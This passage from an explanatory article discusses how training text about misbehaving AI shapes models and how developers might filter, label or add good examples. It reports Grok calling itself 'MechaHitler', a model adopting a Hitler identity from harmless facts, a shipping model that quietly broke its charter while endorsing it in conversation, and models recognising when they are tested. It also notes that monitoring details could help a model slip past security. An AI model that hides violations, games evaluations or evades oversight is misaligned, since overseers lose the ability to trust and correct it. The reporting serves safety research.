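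The case for holding back is stronger for text about a specific model, because a later version may take it as a description of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. Grok 3 called itself "MechaHitler", and Grok 4 did the same after picking up posts about the incident. The case is also stronger for details of how researchers catch misbehaving models. Alek Westover of the safety organisation Redwood Research told Transformer that a model without such details would have to work out for itself how to get round security, and would be more likely to make a mistake that exposed it. Researchers can publish their findings and still, with little effort, ask developers to keep the raw transcripts out of training.

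### What developers could change instead

Developers can change what their models learn from the public debate without changing the debate itself. They could filter out text about hostile AI, but doing this for an existing model would mean repeating pretraining, which is expensive. Even Tice's small models each took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip. The filter also flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. A model that knows little about how AI can go wrong would be less useful to people trying to prevent it, and might fail to recognise a harmful action.

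Filters also miss some training data that makes models behave worse. Qureshi interviewed the AI researcher Owain Evans in the summer of 2026 about a model that had learned individually harmless facts about one man's tastes, such as his favourite soup and composer. The model inferred that the man was Adolf Hitler and began identifying as him. Even a thorough safety check would have passed every fact.

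Labelling is a gentler approach than filtering. Developers could mark stories as examples of good or bad AI and train the model to draw on the good ones. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problem text, whereas a model might learn from labels to recognise bad examples that nobody had marked. Minder and colleagues tried something similar. They kept harmful documents in the training text and inserted comments responding to them, which made the text only about half a percent longer.

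The evidence is strongest for adding good examples. Developers can do this late in training, without repeating pretraining, and in Tice's models doing so lowered general ability by two to four points. But the method gives companies even more influence over what a model values, and Tice and colleagues warn that someone with bad intentions could also use it.

A less obvious drawback is false reassurance. The shipping model that had switched to the cheapest crews still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the model that obeyed it, so a developer who only talked to it would have noticed nothing wrong. OpenAI raises the possibility that text about AI behaviour makes models better at recognising tests instead of better behaved. Redwood found that in some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4 inferred less than 10% of the time that it was being tested, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, explicitly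 said so more than 80% of the time. Redwood thinks this was probably because Sonnet 4.5 had encountered similar tests in training.
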